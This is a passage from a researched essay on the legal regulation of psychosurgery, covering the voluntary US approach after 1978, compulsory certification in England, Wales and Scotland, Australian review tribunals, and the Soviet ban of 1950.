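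Before deciding, officials had met public interest groups, most of which opposed psychosurgery, and professional organizations, which proposed a voluntary body. The department chose the voluntary body and called it the Joint Committee on Psychosurgery. The committee would write guidelines for local review panels, collect data on patients and results, and study consent by people with limited capacity. The department expected surgeons to comply because of professional standards, peer pressure and fear of malpractice suits.

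The idea that the profession could regulate itself was old. Stahl and colleagues quote a 1949 *Stanford Law Review* article that recommended "avoiding legislative fetters" on lobotomy and relying on doctors' high standards. By 1978 surgeons had more reason to fear lawsuits, but a patient who is satisfied, or who no longer minds what he has lost, is unlikely to sue.

The department promised binding rules, stricter than the Commission's, for operations that it supported itself. The rules would ban psychosurgery on prisoners, children, involuntary patients, legally incompetent patients and anyone whom the attending physician judged unable to consent. But the department said that the Public Health Service was neither performing nor supporting any such operations, and that Medicare and Medicaid paid for few, if any. The ban would therefore have affected almost nobody, and only voluntary guidelines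 would have covered the roughly 400 private operations a year. The ban also relied on the attending physician to decide who was unable to consent, although independent review was supposed to check that physician's judgment.

The Commission had rejected a ban because it had some evidence of benefit and because it believed in safeguards. The department relied on the evidence but made the safeguards optional. This may have done little harm if the operations were mostly safe and rarely abused. But the Commission had wanted the register because the evidence was insufficient, and voluntary reporting could not remedy that, since surgeons with poor results could decline to report them. The department said it might seek legislation if the voluntary approach proved ineffective, but without a complete register it would have had trouble judging whether the approach was working.

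The small number of operations was also a weak argument against regulating them. The department counted about 60 surgeons performing psychosurgery, and Annas put the number at about 140. With so few surgeons, a compulsory register would have cost very little.

### What happened to the promises

The department said it would publish proposed rules in a future issue of the Federal Register. There appears to be no record that it did so, or that the Joint Committee ever met, issued guidelines or collected data. The committee may have met and left few records, but it had no visible effect on practice. Stahl and colleagues conclude that officials acted on or enforced few of the Commission's recommendations. Nobody set up the national advisory board or compiled the national data. Stahl and colleagues attribute the idea for the Joint Committee to the Commission, although it came from the professional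 organizations, and they do not describe anything the committee did.

In December 1981 a new presidential commission on medical ethics reviewed how federal agencies protected research subjects. In its report, printed in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (1982), the commission complained that the renamed department had still neither accepted nor rejected the National Commission's advice on research with children and with people in mental institutions. None of the new commission's nine recommendations concerned psychosurgery.

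The new commission had also told the department that the department lacked the legal authority to make institutions follow its rules in research it did not fund. When the department revised its general research rules in January 1981, it dropped a plan to cover such research. This supports what officials had said in 1978, because a department that could not regulate privately funded research was even less able to regulate private treatment.

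*Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, an overview of the National Commission's work, notes that many of the Commission's other recommendations entered the federal rules on human research. Those rules now have separate parts for prisoners and children, but none for psychosurgery. Funding probably explains much of the difference. A university that wanted federal research grants had to accept the department's conditions, but a surgeon treating private patients did not depend on those grants.

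State regulation of psychosurgery was inconsistent. Several states passed laws in the decade after the report, but in 2017 Stahl and colleagues counted 26 states that regulated psychosurgery without defining it and only six that both regulated and defined it. In the 26 states without a definition, it may be unclear whether a law from the 1970s or 1980s applies to implanted electrodes, a question the Commission had answered explicitly in 1977.

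Later writers describe the Commission's report differently. Chandler and colleagues call it "generally favorable", while González and colleagues recall that it recommended significant restrictions. Both are accurate, but the restrictions never took effect as a national system. *Psychiatric neurosurgery in the 21st century* notes that the number of operations fell dramatically over the next 30 years "in any event". The federal scheme therefore cannot have caused that fall. The inquiry may have contributed indirectly, through state laws or surgeons' caution, but without a register it is hard to tell.

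In 2011 another presidential bioethics commission complained that the government had not answered earlier recommendations. According to *Presidential commission promotes reforms*, a trade press article, the commission asked regulators to adopt its proposals or explain why they would not. The 1974 Act had already imposed a similar duty, which led the department to give a reasoned public answer on psychosurgery. But the Commission's term had ended by then, and it could not make the department keep the promises in that answer.

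In 2014 the World Society for Stereotactic and Functional Neurosurgery published its own international guidelines, which were much like the Commission's. They called for a team of specialists to approve each patient and for careful assessment of consent. The society also recommended an independent register of everyone who has neurosurgery for a psychiatric disorder. Stahl and colleagues report that compliance with the guidelines is inconsistent except where federal or state law already requires it.

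## Independent certification in Britain, 1983 to 2026

In 1983 the British Parliament made review of psychosurgery compulsory in England and Wales, whereas American officials had left it mostly to surgeons' goodwill. Since then, a surgeon in England or Wales who wants to destroy brain tissue to treat a mental disorder has needed the patient's own consent and certificates from three people outside the treating team, in private practice as well as public hospitals.

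### Why Parliament singled out psychosurgery

The Mental Health Act of 1959 left it unclear whether doctors could treat a detained patient who refused. The *Mental Health Act 1983* replaced it and set stricter safeguards for some treatments than for others. Doctors could give a detained patient most treatments without consent. ECT, and medication after the first three months, required either the patient's consent or a second opinion from an independent doctor, while psychosurgery required both.

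Parliament did not give its reasons in the Act, but the wording suggests that permanence was one of them. Section 57, which contains the psychosurgery rule, covers operations "for destroying brain tissue or for destroying the functioning of brain tissue", and the Act's emergency rules are stricter for irreversible treatments. Permanence was probably not the only concern, because ministers later extended section 57 to one other treatment, the surgical implantation of hormones to reduce male sex drive, and the effects of an implant can wear off. Like psychosurgery, this procedure is meant to change what a person feels or wants.

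Parliament also extended section 57 to patients who were not detained, although most of the Act's rules on consent protected only detained patients. *Eighth Biennial Report* (Cohen, Wishart and Kinton, 1999) sets out the records of the Mental Health Act Commission (MHAC), which ran the system until 2009. By 1999 doctors had referred at least 286 patients for psychosurgery, only two of whom were detained, so a law covering only detained patients would have protected fewer than 1% of them.

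### How section 57 works

The patient must consent personally, and no relative, guardian or court can consent instead. Under the *Mental Health Act 1983*, three people appointed by the regulator must then certify that the patient has consented and can understand the operation's nature, purpose and likely effects. One is a doctor, who cannot be the clinician responsible for the patient or the person in charge of the treatment, and the other two cannot be doctors. The Mental Health Act Commission appointed all three until 2009, when the Care Quality Commission took over in England and Healthcare Inspectorate Wales in Wales.

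The doctor also has to certify that the operation is appropriate, but must first consult two people who have been professionally involved in the patient's treatment. One must be a nurse, and the other must be someone who is neither a nurse nor a doctor, such as a psychologist or social worker. They only advise, though they may know the patient far better than a visiting doctor does.

Any of the three certifiers can stop an operation by refusing to certify the patient's consent. The doctor can also stop it on its merits, even if a competent patient wants it. The judges in *Aden v. Younger* were willing to give California's three physicians the same kind of power. The British panel is better suited than California's to judging consent, because two of its members do not share the surgeon's professional assumptions. But only one doctor on the panel judges whether the operation will help.

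The law gives that doctor little guidance. In *Assessment and certification of neurosurgery for mental disorder*, Langley drew on experience as one of the appointed doctors to argue that the profession needed agreed criteria for judging consent and likely benefit. Without them, two certifying doctors could reach opposite conclusions about the same patient. At first the doctor had to certify that the operation was likely to relieve the patient's condition or stop it getting worse. Since November 2008 the doctor has only had to find the operation "appropriate", considering the disorder and all other circumstances. Section 57 no longer mentions likely benefit, though a careful doctor would still consider it.

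Patients can withdraw consent at any time before the operation. Section 60 of the Act also treats patients who lose capacity before then as having withdrawn it.

### Emergencies

Section 62 lifts these requirements for some urgent treatment. Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019), in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*, explain what it allows:

| Why the treatment is immediately necessary | Which treatments doctors may give without consent or independent approval |
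|---|---|
| To save the patient's life | Any |
| To prevent a serious deterioration | Only reversible ones |
| To relieve serious suffering | Only ones that are reversible and not hazardous |
| To stop the patient from being violent or a danger to anyone, with the minimum interference necessary | Only ones that are reversible and not hazardous |

Psychosurgery is irreversible, so doctors could use only the life-saving exception. Pugh and colleagues find it hard to imagine how surgeons could carry out such an extensive procedure that urgently. The exception for violence would not have allowed an amygdalotomy like the one planned in Detroit. Section 57 does not cover deep brain stimulation, a separate gap in the law of England and Wales.

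### Did review screen cases or deter them?

Each MHAC report covers two years. The table combines the figures in Cohen, Wishart and Kinton's report with those in the MHAC's last report, Kinton (2009), *Coercion and consent*.

| Period | Referrals | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1985 | 57 | 28.5 |
| 1985–1987 | 54 | 27 |
| 1987–1989 | Not collected | – |
| 1989–1991 | 52 | 26 |
| 1991–1993 | 46 | 23 |
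| 1993–1995 | 30 | 15 |
| 1995–1997 | 30 | 15 |
| 1997–1999 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 2007–2009 | 2 | 1 |

The certifiers approved all 17 referrals in 1997–1999 and both referrals in 2007–2009. If they had been refusing 15% of cases, the chance of approving all 19 would have been only about 5%, so refusals were probably uncommon in those years. They also approved at least four repeat operations in Cardiff between 1995 and 1999, including one for a patient whose first operation had not achieved the desired result. Oregon's board, by contrast, approved only one of its six requests.

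A perfect approval rate might mean that certification was a formality, or that weak cases never reached the certifiers. A psychiatrist had to refer the patient, and a specialist centre had to be willing to operate. Doctors who know that three outsiders will interview their patient also have a reason to drop doubtful cases early. The MHAC counted only the patients whom doctors referred, so its figures cannot show how many others the doctors considered.

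Referrals hardly fell in the first eight years, from 57 to 52 per two-year period. Over the next eight they fell by two-thirds, although the rules had not changed. Doctors may have become more reluctant to face review, but other plausible explanations include newer drugs and the loss of surgical centres. In 1997–1999 surgeons performed 11 operations in Cardiff and six at two London hospitals. By 2009 Cardiff was the only centre left in England and Wales. Kinton knew of no patients who had gone to Dundee, the one Scottish centre, so travel to Scotland does not explain the fall. One of the two patients in 2007–2009 had a certificate but could not get funding for the operation, and eventually had it privately.

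Review could have had a larger effect when it began. Valenstein's comparison of British and American rates implies that Britain had roughly 200 operations a year in the early 1970s. Once the Act was in force, England and Wales had fewer than 30 referrals a year. Most of the decline therefore came before the Act or as it took effect, but it is unclear from these figures how much came at each point. Review may have discouraged some referrals, but it probably did not cause most of the later fall.

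### What happened to the patients

Every lawful operation needed certificates, so the MHAC could count all the operations. Nobody could do this in the United States after officials there declined to set up a compulsory register. The MHAC also required practitioners to send a progress report six months after each operation and invited patients to send their own.

It received 31 practitioners' reports in 1997–1999. Nineteen described a benefit, eight described little or no progress, and four patients appeared to have got worse. If these patients were a fair sample, the true share who benefited could plausibly be between 44% and 76%, and the share who got worse between 5% and 29%. There was no comparison group, so the patients who got worse, and some of those who improved, might have done so without surgery. Cohen, Wishart and Kinton thought that results were hard to judge partly because aftercare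 was poor, and wanted the surgeons routinely involved in follow-up.

The reports also show that 14 of the 17 people referred in 1997–1999 were women, 16 were white, and the youngest was 28. Women are more likely than men to have depression, which may explain part of the imbalance, but the proportion of women (82%) is well above the 56% that Valenstein found among American patients. With so few cases, the difference could still be partly chance.

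### Scotland's exception

Scotland began with almost the same rule. A section of its earlier mental health law, *Treatment requiring consent and a second opinion*, required the patient to consent, and a doctor and two laypeople appointed by the Mental Welfare Commission to certify that consent. In the 1990s a government working group reviewed whether Scotland should offer the surgery. *Status of neurosurgery for mental disorder in Scotland* (Matthews and Eljamel, 2018) reports that the group recommended keeping it only for obsessive-compulsive disorder and mood disorders that had resisted treatment, and that it called for a national advisory committee and annual reports from the surgeons.

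The Mental Health (Care and Treatment) (Scotland) Act 2003, in force from October 2005, kept the consent and certification requirements for patients with capacity and introduced a procedure for operating on patients without it. An independent doctor and two laypeople must certify that the patient cannot consent and does not object, and the doctor must find that the operation is in the patient's best interests. The patient's own doctor must then obtain an order from the Court of Session, Scotland's senior civil court, declaring the operation lawful.

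Scotland's rule for adults unable to consent is close to what the American Commission recommended, including the patient's right to object. But Scotland does not require a guardian's consent or a national board's approval, so its court has to judge the evidence of benefit case by case.

### What the 2025 reform changes

The *Mental Health Act 2025* amends the 1983 Act, which remains the main mental health law in England and Wales. The 2025 Act keeps the consent rule and the three certifiers, but the certifiers will have to apply different tests once the relevant provisions are in force.

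The certifiers will have to find that the patient has capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which requires a person to be able to use and weigh information as well as understand it. The difference could matter for a severely depressed patient who understands that surgery might leave her apathetic but cannot give the risk any weight because she expects nothing from the future. Pugh and colleagues thought the consent requirement already implied this wider test, but writing it into section 57 makes it harder for a certifier to overlook. For patients under 16 the test will be "competence", so the law will still set no minimum age, whereas California bars psychosurgery on anyone under 18.

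The doctor will also have to certify that the operation has a "reasonable prospect" of relieving the disorder or its symptoms, or of stopping them from getting worse. This puts benefit back into the test, although a reasonable prospect may be a lower standard than the likelihood the law required before 2008.

The person in charge of the treatment will have to consider the alternatives, encourage the patient to take part in the decision, and take account of the patient's "past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values". That includes listening to people the patient has named. The certifying doctor must confirm that all this happened. This is useful for an operation that might change what someone cares about, because it gives doctors a reason to find out what that is before surgery. But the new section does not require them to compare those values with how the patient lives afterward.

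Under one change, certifiers will be able to interview patients by telephone or video when they think it appropriate, which could weaken the safeguard. A telephone call makes it harder to notice that a patient is frightened, or that somebody else in the room is prompting the answers. With so few cases, visiting every patient would cost little. In the 1990s the certifiers travelled to County Louth in Ireland to assess a patient.

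None of these changes took effect when the Act became law on 18 December 2025. The forum notices *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* and *MHA 2025 amendments* list the provisions that began then and in February and April 2026. These deal with matters such as tribunals, transfers of prisoners and the human rights duties of care providers, and none alters section 57. The law firm Mills & Reeve, summarizing a Care Quality Commission report, expects the whole reform to take about ten years. *Unofficial update to DHSC Keeling Schedule* (Ruck Keene, 2026) shows how the 1983 Act will read once the reform is complete.

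### Should the consent rule be absolute?

The rule in England and Wales excludes people whose illness has taken away their capacity to consent, and they may be the ones suffering most. A patient too depressed to speak or eat can be given ECT without her consent if an independent doctor approves, but she cannot have psychosurgery, however many other treatments have failed. Even a clear request she made while she still had capacity would not be enough.

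She might have a lot to gain. Of the two patients certified in 2007–2009, one, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder, had been living in hospital. After a capsulotomy he was preparing to move to supported accommodation, which had seemed very unlikely before. The other, a woman with depression, also improved. They described the change to the MHAC in phrases like "got my life back". Two successes are too few to show how often the operation works. But if surgery can help people who are able to consent this much, it may do the same for some who are not.

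Nobody knows how many people the rule excludes. They are probably a minority of those whom surgeons would consider, because many people with severe depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder keep their capacity to consent. If so, the rule does less harm overall, but this doesn't reduce the harm to each person it excludes.

The evidence of benefit is the main reason to keep the consent requirement. In the MHAC's follow-up, 12 of the 31 patients had made little or no progress or had got worse. A patient with capacity can decide whether to accept those odds, but if the patient lacks capacity, someone else would be taking a permanent risk with the patient's mind, as Howard Dully's father and stepmother did with his.

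The certifiers' record also counts against relying on review alone. They stopped no operations among the 19 patients referred in 1997–1999 and 2007–2009. One patient withdrew consent after the certifiers had approved the operation, and it did not go ahead. Without the consent rule, patients would depend on the certifiers' judgment.

Scotland allows an exception for patients who cannot consent only if they do not object and a court is involved. But a patient who is too withdrawn to consent may also be too withdrawn to object, so the first condition gives the least protection to some of the people the exception is meant to help. The court is a stronger check because its judges have no part in the treatment. They would still depend on specialists to assess whether the operation is likely to work, as Kinton observed of courts that authorize ECT for children. In a field this small, most of the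 available specialists may already believe in the surgery.

A narrower change would help some of the people now excluded. Parliament could let patients consent in advance, while they still have capacity, with the three certifiers interviewing them at that point. The operation could then go ahead if they later lost capacity, as long as they showed no sign of objecting. This would respect patients' own judgment and give nobody else the power to choose surgery for them. It would not help people who lost capacity before anyone asked them. The English rule is harsh for those people, but it is safer until there is much better evidence of benefit than 31 uncontrolled reports.

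## Review boards and tribunals in Australia

In several Australian states, a board or tribunal holds a hearing and decides whether psychosurgery can go ahead. In England and Wales, three appointed people instead interview each patient and sign a certificate. According to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report, Australian surgeons performed about 83 operations a year in the 1970s, three times the American rate per head.

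The number of operations soon fell. *The present status of psychosurgery in Australia and New Zealand* (1992), a survey of neurosurgeons, found an average of nine operations a year in the two countries during the 1980s, and about two a year by the end of the decade. One centre in Sydney performed 90% of the operations. About a quarter of the surgeons did not reply, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher, but the missing replies could not account for so large a fall.

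Most Australian states had laws on psychosurgery by the time of the survey, but these probably do not explain most of the decline. If surgeons performed two operations a year in the late 1980s and averaged nine a year over the decade, they must have performed about a dozen a year in the early 1980s. Most of the fall from 83 had therefore happened before Victoria passed its law in 1986. In Britain, too, much of the decline came before or around the time of the 1983 Act.

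### Victoria's specialist board

Under the 1986 Act, nobody in Victoria could have psychosurgery without the approval of the Psychosurgery Review Board. *Psychosurgery Review Board*, a short account by former member Ian Freckelton, sets out what the Board had to decide. Freckelton served first as a community member nominated by the Council for Civil Liberties and later as a lawyer member, so a group with no stake in the surgery nominated at least one of the Board's members.

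The Act covered implanted electrodes as well as operations that destroy tissue, if the purpose was to alter thoughts, emotions or behaviour. Doctors at the Royal Melbourne Hospital therefore had to apply to the Board when they began using deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Deep brain stimulation for severe treatment-resistant obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes their first seven procedures, all of which the Board approved. These approvals do not show how strict the Board was, because a study of people who had the surgery would leave out anyone whose application failed.

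### The law now in force

In July 2014 Victoria abolished the Board and gave its work to the Mental Health Tribunal, which spends most of its time deciding whether doctors may treat people against their will. An Act passed in 2022 now governs the Tribunal. The Mental Health Tribunal's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) gives only two tests for neurosurgery, fewer than the Board applied. Western Australia's conditions, in the last column, are close to the Board's.

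| What the reviewers must find | Victoria, 1986 Act | Victoria now | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has personally given informed consent | Yes | Yes, in writing | Yes |
| The operation is worthwhile | It has clinical merit and is appropriate | It "will benefit the person" | It has clinical merit and is appropriate |
| Other treatments have failed | Yes | No separate test | Yes |
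| The surgeon is qualified | Yes | No separate test | Yes |
| The hospital is suitable | Yes | No separate test | Yes |

Victoria's shorter list is not necessarily weaker. Tribunal members can hardly decide that an operation will benefit someone without asking who will perform it and what else doctors have tried. Read literally, "will benefit" is also stricter than "clinical merit", since no surgeon can promise that a particular patient will improve. In practice the Tribunal must be accepting less than certainty, but the test does not specify how likely the benefit must be, so two panels could set different thresholds.

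A change in the definition may matter more. The 1986 Act covered surgery meant to alter a person's thoughts, emotions or behaviour, whatever the diagnosis. The present law, like the 2014 Act, covers surgery "for the purpose of treatment". Chandler and colleagues point out that the 2014 Act defined mental illness as a significant disturbance of thought, mood, perception or memory, which appears to exclude addiction, as well as aggression in people with an intellectual disability. If they are right, a surgeon could implant electrodes to make a man with an intellectual disability less aggressive without asking the Tribunal. Under the 1986 Act, the Board would have had to approve the same operation. Ordinary medical law would still apply, but people like him have a particularly strong claim to independent review because their behaviour mainly troubles others.

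### How the Tribunal decides

A psychiatrist can apply only after the patient has consented in writing, and the Victorian Department of Health's *Neurosurgery for mental illness* confirms that no one else, including a guardian or parent, can consent on the patient's behalf. The Tribunal must decide within 30 business days. A lawyer, a psychiatrist and a community member hear the case, with the lawyer presiding, and they announce their decision at the end of the hearing. The patient or the psychiatrist can ask for written reasons, or ask a second tribunal to rehear the whole case.

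Since February 2022 the Tribunal has held its hearings by video, though it can send a member to the hospital when video is unsuitable. Video hearings have the same drawback as the remote interviews that England plans to allow. The Tribunal could avoid it by sending a member to each of its few neurosurgery hearings.

The Tribunal held three such hearings in 2022–23, four in 2023–24 and five in 2024–25. The five applications in 2024–25 all came from the Royal Melbourne Hospital's neuropsychiatry centre and proposed deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the Tribunal granted them all. Three of the patients lived in Victoria, one in South Australia and one in New South Wales, which bans psychosurgery.

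Five approvals in a row are weak evidence about how carefully the Tribunal reviewed the applications. In the same year it refused 90 of 749 applications to give adults ECT, or 12%. If it refused neurosurgery applications at the same rate, it would still approve five in a row about 53% of the time. As in Britain, doctors may also be dropping weak cases before they apply.

### Contested consent

In none of the five approvals did the Tribunal reject a patient's consent to neurosurgery. Its contested ECT cases are the nearest guide to how it might do so, although the law on ECT is different. Adults who have capacity decide for themselves whether to have ECT, and the Tribunal can order it only for those who lack capacity.

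One patient, whom the Mental Health Tribunal called MFG, had been in hospital for four weeks with agitation, disordered thinking and poor sleep, and medication had not helped much. He wanted electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), but his doctors thought him too ill to weigh the information and applied for an order. At the hearing he said he understood that ECT had an 80% chance of working and hoped it would help him start a new life, including a business. The doctors agreed that he had improved over the previous three days but worried that he might quickly get worse again. The Tribunal found that he could use and weigh the information, so he could make the decision himself.

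Another patient, OXQ, could describe ECT and give reasons for refusing it, including memory loss after earlier treatment. But she also believed that her doctors were acting out of jealousy, that they were already giving her ECT, and that she would go home at once if she refused it. The Tribunal decided that these beliefs prevented her from weighing the decision, so she lacked capacity even though she could describe the procedure correctly.

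In these cases the Tribunal follows a 2018 court ruling, *PBU & NJE v Mental Health Tribunal*, which presumes that people have capacity and sets a fairly low threshold for it. That threshold protects patients who refuse ECT, but it also makes it easier to accept doubtful consent from patients who ask for neurosurgery. The US National Commission, by contrast, had made it harder to consent than to refuse. Victoria relies on its second test, benefit, to stop an operation that a patient has capacity to choose but should not have.

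### Western Australia's criteria

Western Australia's Mental Health Act 2014 has the most detailed criteria in Australia. It defines psychosurgery as using surgery or electrodes to make a lesion intended to alter a person's thoughts, emotions or behaviour permanently, or using electrodes without a lesion to influence or alter them temporarily. The definition excludes behaviour caused by epileptic activity. It depends on the surgeon's intent, as the US National Commission's did, and treats permanent and temporary changes alike.

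Mental Health Tribunal's *Chapter 7*, a guide for members of the state's own tribunal, explains the five conditions for approval:

1. The patient gives informed consent. Doctors must explain the operation well enough for a balanced judgment, warn of its risks, and describe any alternatives that are too poorly understood to recommend. The patient must also have enough time to think, and a chance to discuss the decision and get advice elsewhere.
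2. The operation has clinical merit and is appropriate in the circumstances.
3. Doctors have properly tried every reasonably available alternative that was likely to bring enough lasting benefit, and none has done so.
4. The neurosurgeon is suitably qualified and experienced.
5. The hospital is a suitable place for the operation.

Even if an application meets all five, the tribunal must also consider the views of carers, close family and other personal supporters, what would happen to the patient's treatment and care without the operation, the nature and degree of any significant risk, and whether the operation is likely to promote and maintain the patient's health and wellbeing. It may also consider anything else it finds relevant.

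One part of the consent rule suits operations that might change what a person cares about. Doctors normally need to mention only what a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, but if they know, or should know, that this patient would care about something else, they must mention that too. If a composer has told her psychiatrist that she would rather stay ill than lose interest in music, she should therefore be told that the operation might reduce her spontaneity, even if most patients would not ask about it. This protection works only if somebody finds out beforehand what the patient values, and none of the five conditions requires that.

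Family members might supply some of this information, since they often know what a person was like before the illness. The tribunal can use what they say, which gives Western Australia a better reason to involve them than California had in the rule that *Aden v. Younger* struck down. But family members might also want the patient to be quieter, so the tribunal should hear from the patient separately.

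The Act gives members no further guidance on the other four conditions. It does not say how much evidence establishes clinical merit, or how many operations make a surgeon experienced. Langley wanted agreed criteria to fill a similar gap in England. Western Australia partly compensates for the lack of guidance with a larger panel of a lawyer, a neurosurgeon, two psychiatrists and a community member.

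Psychosurgery on anyone under 16 is banned in the state, and performing it carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. Patients aged 16 or 17 must show that they have capacity, while the law presumes that adults have it. Chandler and colleagues add that the rules for emergency psychiatric treatment exclude psychosurgery, so the state has no counterpart to England's exception for life-saving treatment.

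An adult in Western Australia can also consent to psychosurgery in advance through a formal health directive, which English law does not allow. If the patient later lost capacity and began to resist, the tribunal could take the resistance into account under its power to consider anything relevant, but an express right to object would protect the patient better.

Western Australia's rules are untested. The state's tribunal had not considered any applications for psychosurgery, according to Mental Health Tribunal's *Other Applications*, a web page it last reviewed in February 2026. Western Australia has a little over 40% of Victoria's population, so if its residents sought surgery as often as Victorians did in 2024–25, the tribunal would receive about one application a year. The long list of conditions may deter doctors, but a lack of money and of hospitals offering the treatment could explain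 the lack of applications just as well. RANZCP's *Deep Brain Stimulation in psychiatric practice*, a memorandum from the Australian and New Zealand psychiatrists' college, notes that Medicare, the public insurance scheme, paid for deep brain stimulation for movement disorders but not psychiatric ones. Only specialist clinics and hospitals doing research offered it to psychiatric patients.

### Consent by a tribunal in South Australia

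According to South Australia's Law Handbook, the state allows psychosurgery on patients who cannot consent if the South Australian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (SACAT) consents for them. Patients who can consent must do so in writing. The patient must be at least 16, and the surgeon, two psychiatrists who have examined the patient separately, and a treatment panel must all authorize the operation. The surgeon must report to the state's Chief Psychiatrist within three months.

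The Victorian and Western Australian tribunals check a choice that the patient has made, while SACAT makes the choice for the patient. The treatment panel must also approve the operation. According to SACAT's *Consent to prescribed medical treatment*, only a doctor or mental health clinician can apply. A relative like Howard Dully's stepmother could not apply herself, though she could still press a doctor to do it.

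This rule could help someone who is too ill to decide and so could not have the operation in Victoria. It is also riskier than Scotland's exception, because the Law Handbook lists no similar bar on operating on a patient who objects. A tribunal would be unlikely to ignore a patient's protests, but the law should not leave this to the members' judgment when the operation destroys tissue.

It is unclear how often SACAT has used this power, if at all. The South Australian who applied in Melbourne in 2024–25 had to consent personally because Victorian law governed the operation. SACAT could not have consented on the patient's behalf, so the South Australian exception is of little use to patients who have to travel to Victoria for surgery.

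### A specialist board or a general tribunal?

Victoria has tried both a specialist board and a general tribunal, but the comparison is limited because few figures on the Board's refusals, delays or patient outcomes are public. The number of Tribunal hearings rose from three to five in two years, so review by the Tribunal has not stopped a hospital from offering deep brain stimulation.

A specialist board sees every case and can learn from earlier ones. Only five of the 13,029 hearings Victoria's Tribunal held in 2024–25 were about neurosurgery, so many of its members may never hear such a case. Members who do hear one face a hospital team that has made every recent application and knows the procedure far better than they do. A neurosurgeon on the panel, as in Western Australia, would make it easier to question that team.

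A general tribunal removes the need for a separate board for each unusual treatment, and it can still bring in experts. The Age (2017) reported that another tribunal, apparently Queensland's, had received three applications for psychosurgery in a year. Its panel included specialists from the psychiatrists' and surgeons' colleges. Queensland bans operations that deliberately destroy brain tissue to treat mental illness, but lets its tribunal approve electrodes for patients who consent.

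The Victorian Tribunal's workload has grown by 30% in two years. It completed every hearing the law required in 2024–25, but it postponed some, and its president warned that further growth like this would almost certainly leave some hearings undone. The Mental Health Tribunal's *Quarterly Activity Report* (2026) records 3,424 hearings in the first three months of 2026, about 5% more than the quarterly average in 2024–25, so the growth may have slowed. When hearings exceed capacity, the Tribunal gives ECT applications the highest priority. This is sensible, because a few days' delay matters more to someone who urgently needs ECT than a six-week wait for elective surgery does to someone who has been ill for years. If a specialist board heard the surgery applications, they would not compete with ECT cases, but the board might take longer to assemble.

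Neither arrangement guarantees independence. Members of a small board may get to know the few surgeons who appear before it and become reluctant to refuse them. This is less likely on a large tribunal, though its members also deal with the same hospitals in other cases. The Victorian government appoints its tribunal's members for up to five years and can reappoint them. A simple safeguard for either kind of body is to let an outside group nominate a member, as the Council for Civil Liberties did for the Board.

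Victoria's Tribunal publishes a selection of its reasons with names removed. Its annual report also lists the hospital, diagnosis, treatment and result for each neurosurgery application, but not why the members believed the patient had truly consented or would benefit. With so few patients, all from one hospital, publishing full reasons could identify a patient, so the Tribunal would have to leave out personal details or combine several cases in one account.

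The Tribunal could also publish what happened to the patients. According to the Victorian Department of Health, psychiatrists in Victoria must report to the Chief Psychiatrist three months and nine to twelve months after the operation. Oregon's board was entitled to such reports itself. If the Chief Psychiatrist passed them to the Tribunal, its members could find out whether the patients they had expected to benefit did.

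## Bans, partial bans and the movement of patients and surgeons

In 2024–25, Victoria's Tribunal approved electrode implants for five patients. One came from New South Wales, where implanting them would have been a crime. Few places have banned the surgery so strictly. NEURON, a European network that funds brain research, writes that psychosurgery "was forbidden in many countries" after psychiatric drugs arrived, but that phrase covers several different situations.

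A legislature can make psychosurgery a crime for all patients, or forbid it only for some, such as children or people who cannot consent. A professional society can resolve that its members should not perform it, but the resolution has no legal force. Surgeons can also stop without any rule against it, as most did in the 1950s and 1960s. A patient who wants the surgery may be unable to get it in any of these situations, but it could return more easily in some than in others. Surgeons who stopped by choice can resume without permission, while even a much safer version of a criminalized operation has to wait until the law changes.

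Japan has had a professional ban since 1975, when its national society of psychiatrists and neurologists passed a general resolution against psychosurgery during a public controversy. Chandler and colleagues class the resolution as non-legal. A surgeon who ignored it would not have committed an offence, but might have struggled to find a psychiatrist willing to refer a patient. The resolution came 24 years before the first report of deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, so the society's members cannot have had that treatment in mind.

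### The Soviet order of 1950

The Soviet Union banned lobotomy while most Western countries were still performing it in large numbers. Soviet surgeons had used the operation since 1944, mainly for schizophrenia. Isaak Babtchin, a surgeon in Leningrad, reported 125 cases. Zajicek (2017), in *Banning the Soviet Lobotomy*, finds that supporters defended it as a last resort that made patients easier to manage in hospital and allowed some to return to work. Opponents saw mental illness as a process involving the whole body, and thought the injury to the brain mattered more than the change in behaviour. The two sides disagreed on medical grounds, much as doctors in the West did.

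Between 1947 and 1949, Soviet psychiatrists competing for control of institutions attacked their rivals with slogans from Communist Party campaigns. The party newspaper *Pravda* published a letter from two provincial doctors who called leucotomy "an example of impotence of bourgeois medicine", and the health ministry called a special meeting of its scientific council the next day. Lichterman (2006) used the unpublished transcript of that meeting in *Why was psychosurgery prohibited in the USSR?* The operation's defenders pointed to the growing number of hopeless, chronically ill patients. Its critics compared the results to the ideas of "American imperialists, who are looking for robots".

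On 9 December 1950 the health minister, E. Smirnov, signed the order. *On the History of Psychosurgery in Russia* (Lichterman, 1993) gives an English translation. Smirnov complained that doctors had started using leucotomy without an adequate theory or clinical trials, that it worked no better than other treatments, and that it caused irreversible changes which made further treatment impossible. He added that it contradicted the physiology of Ivan Pavlov, known for his work on conditioned reflexes.

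The complaints about missing trials and permanent damage were sound, and the Canadian controlled study of 1964 later supported Smirnov's doubts about benefit. The appeal to Pavlov was not a medical reason. Pavlov had died in 1936 and, according to Lichterman, never wrote about psychosurgery. The order named three psychiatrists, all Jewish, as responsible for introducing the operation, and officials used the order as a pretext to dismiss Jewish doctors. Lichterman also repeats one witness's account that a senior party official had provoked the order after his son underwent a leucotomy against the father's will. This is hearsay, but if it is true, a family's grievance about consent did more to bring about the order than any trial.

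The order covered only prefrontal leucotomy for neuropsychiatric disorders, but it discouraged other operations too. In the early 1970s a dissertation mentioned that thalamotomy, a small lesion in the thalamus, eased the emotional side of severe pain. The scientific council of Moscow's main neurosurgical institute debated this at length because such operations seemed to conflict with the order. Soviet surgeons began arguing for psychosurgery again only in 1982, by reviewing foreign reports. A St Petersburg institute later took up cingulotomy for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

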